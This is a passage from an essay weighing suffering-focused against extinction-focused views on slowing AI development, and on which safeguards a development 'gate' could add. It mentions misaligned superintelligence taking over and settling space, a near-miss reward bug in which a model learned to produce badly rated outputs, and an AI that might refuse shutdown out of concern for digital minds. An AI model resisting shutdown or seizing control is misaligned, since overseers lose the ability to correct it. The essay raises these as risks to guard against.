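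Some catastrophes would kill most people but not everyone. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor estimates about an 80–93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space settlement. He thinks the rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse than ours, though he isn't confident. So some of the probability in the "no civilisation" row may belong to an indifferent civilisation that arises a few centuries later.

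### Which civilisation would contain more suffering?

On the suffering-focused view, the value of the narrow gate depends mostly on whether indifferent humans would cause more suffering than misaligned AI. Sotala and Gloor describe how each could cause suffering. An AI successfully trained to care only about humans might ignore the pain of every other mind it used. If alignment failed, the AI might put no value on avoiding anyone's pain. They suggest that such an AI could cause vastly more suffering than an advanced human civilisation, because humans have an interest in helping one another. A reader who agrees might score the AI civilisation at –90, which would make the narrow gate an improvement.

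DiGiovanni gives reasons to doubt that ranking. An AI with human values might be especially keen to fill space with sentient life and might not prevent the suffering in it, whereas an AI with an unrelated goal would create minds only when they were useful. Better alignment would also help a malevolent ruler control his AI, but it would put decision-makers in a better position to think before anyone settled space. DiGiovanni concludes that work on alignment is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks.

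Gloor is a little more favourable. He thinks alignment is probably good on "downside-focused" views, which in practice prioritise making bad outcomes less likely, but that it carries a large risk of making things worse. Preventing extinction from other causes looks unpromising to him on these views, because survival makes it more likely that someone will settle space and spread suffering there. But a misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space itself, so letting it take over wouldn't prevent the suffering that might follow.

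His main worry about alignment is a near miss, in which an AI's goals are almost right. An AI with an unrelated goal would have no particular reason to create minds, but one with the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible, and a mistaken idea of happiness, might fill the universe with miserable ones. DiGiovanni mentions a small example that has already happened. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid responses people rated badly, but because of a bug, the model learned to produce as many of them as it could.

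The four outcomes leave out near misses, and adding one could change the result. If a near miss has a suffering-focused value of –500, and the broad gate raises its chance from 0 to 1% while lowering the chance of the AI civilisation by one percentage point, the broad gate's advantage over fast development falls from 5.6 points to 0.9. A slightly larger chance of a near miss would eliminate that advantage. However, a gate that required real understanding should catch some of these errors. OpenAI's bug, for example, was a hidden deviation that was obvious once anybody read the output.

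Suffering-focused writers are divided about slowing AI. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, says it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial, whether or not one shares his priorities. He isn't opposed to campaigning for one, but he expects other work on s-risks to do more good. He complains that people in the debate treat human control as good and loss of control as bad, when both could end horribly. To show how unclear it is which would be worse, he cites Brian Tomasik's estimate of a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

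The model's values for human control are more pessimistic than Tomasik's estimate. Under fast development, the two human-controlled outcomes average about –42 on the suffering-focused view, compared with –30 for the AI civilisation. Tomasik's near-even odds don't necessarily mean equal amounts of suffering, but setting the AI civilisation to –42 is a simple way to represent them. With that change, the narrow gate still comes out worse, because it makes the indifferent civilisation more likely and leaves the open future as unlikely as before.

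Other people support a pause because of suffering. One supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, says they care much more about preventing intense suffering than preventing extinction. They would still focus on extinction in public, because they think people understand it better and that talking about it is less likely to backfire. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends talking about suffering instead. It argues that leaders have got used to warnings that AI could kill everyone, and that asking them for their "P(suffering)" might have more effect.

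### Why the camps should cooperate anyway

In the first table, the outcome with no civilisation scores best on the suffering-focused numbers. But Gloor says that people with these views should not increase extinction risk. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern about suffering, and nearly everybody wants humanity to survive. He suggests that reducing extinction risk can be part of a fair compromise, in which work to reduce s-risks offsets some of the expected harm.

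Fighting would also waste effort. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to agree on a safer way of exploring. Campaigners could waste money on gates in the same way, with those focused on extinction spending it to get a narrow gate and those focused on suffering spending it to block that gate.

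A rule that allowed people to sabotage those they disagreed with would also apply within each camp. Two people could both think that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness, and disagree only about how well the future will go. The optimist would want humanity to spread through space and the pessimist wouldn't. Under this rule, they would have to work against each other despite having the same values.

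Each camp can also do a lot for the other. Gloor points out that if 99% of a huge population is happy and 1% is in agony, nearly everyone would welcome a remedy that helped the 1%, whereas only people with strict views would welcome one that also prevented the happy lives. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, but still calls AI safety an important area in which altruists can advance many different values.

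### What to add to a gate

The narrow gate wouldn't need to change much to satisfy both camps. Suppose its probabilities stayed the same, but it came with protections that reduced suffering in the indifferent civilisation. Its suffering-focused score would match fast development's if that civilisation's value rose from –60 to –48.5, about a fifth less bad. The protections might make the civilisation worse for humans, but the extinction-focused camp would still prefer the gate to fast development unless the protections reduced the civilisation's value to humans from 40 to below about 28.

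That leaves plenty of room for a deal, but extinction-focused people could get most of what they want without one, and suffering-focused people are too few to demand much. They would have to rely on the protections requiring little sacrifice from others, and on other people being unsure of their own moral views.

The first addition would be a test of concern for animals and digital minds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists AI aligned with flawed values as a source of suffering separate from misuse and misalignment, and urges developers and policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering. A gate could require this assessment before a developer trains its next model. Evaluators could use tasks like those in the travel agent experiment, and similar tasks involving digital systems that might be able to suffer. People who already take the suffering of animals and digital minds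 seriously should help write the test, because the overseers may share the model's flaws.

Extinction-focused people might worry that an AI with strong concern for digital minds would refuse to let anyone shut down it or its copies. Suffering-focused people also have reason for caution, because an AI that cared about suffering would be vulnerable to threats from its rivals. Both problems suggest testing for a limit on the AI's own behaviour, such as declining to cause severe suffering and telling its overseers why. An AI with this kind of limit needn't resist shutdown, and rivals would gain less by threatening it, because the limit would apply only to its own actions.

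The second addition would be a rule on creating digital minds. It could let developers study a small number of systems that might suffer, but bar them from making millions of copies until researchers could assess how those systems fared. The rule should cover weak models too, and its limits should rise in steps. People focused on extinction risk would also benefit, because fewer possible victims would mean less pressure to free systems that might be dangerous.

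Sotala and Gloor's fail-safe measures could be a third addition. They think it is much easier to give an AI goals that avoid terrible futures than goals that produce excellent ones. One proposal is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is to build AI systems that never contain a complete description of what humans value, so a bug that reversed their goals couldn't direct them towards what humans most fear. The second proposal might be hard to combine with a broad gate, which would probably need AI that understood human values well.

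Developers should also be able to revise these tests. Gloor worries that people might permanently build a definition of suffering into AI that leaves out victims they would have come to care about later, such as digital minds as simple as insects. A gate that fixed today's list of who can suffer would repeat the mistake it was meant to prevent, so evaluators would need to reconsider the list every few years and retest models that had already passed against the new version.
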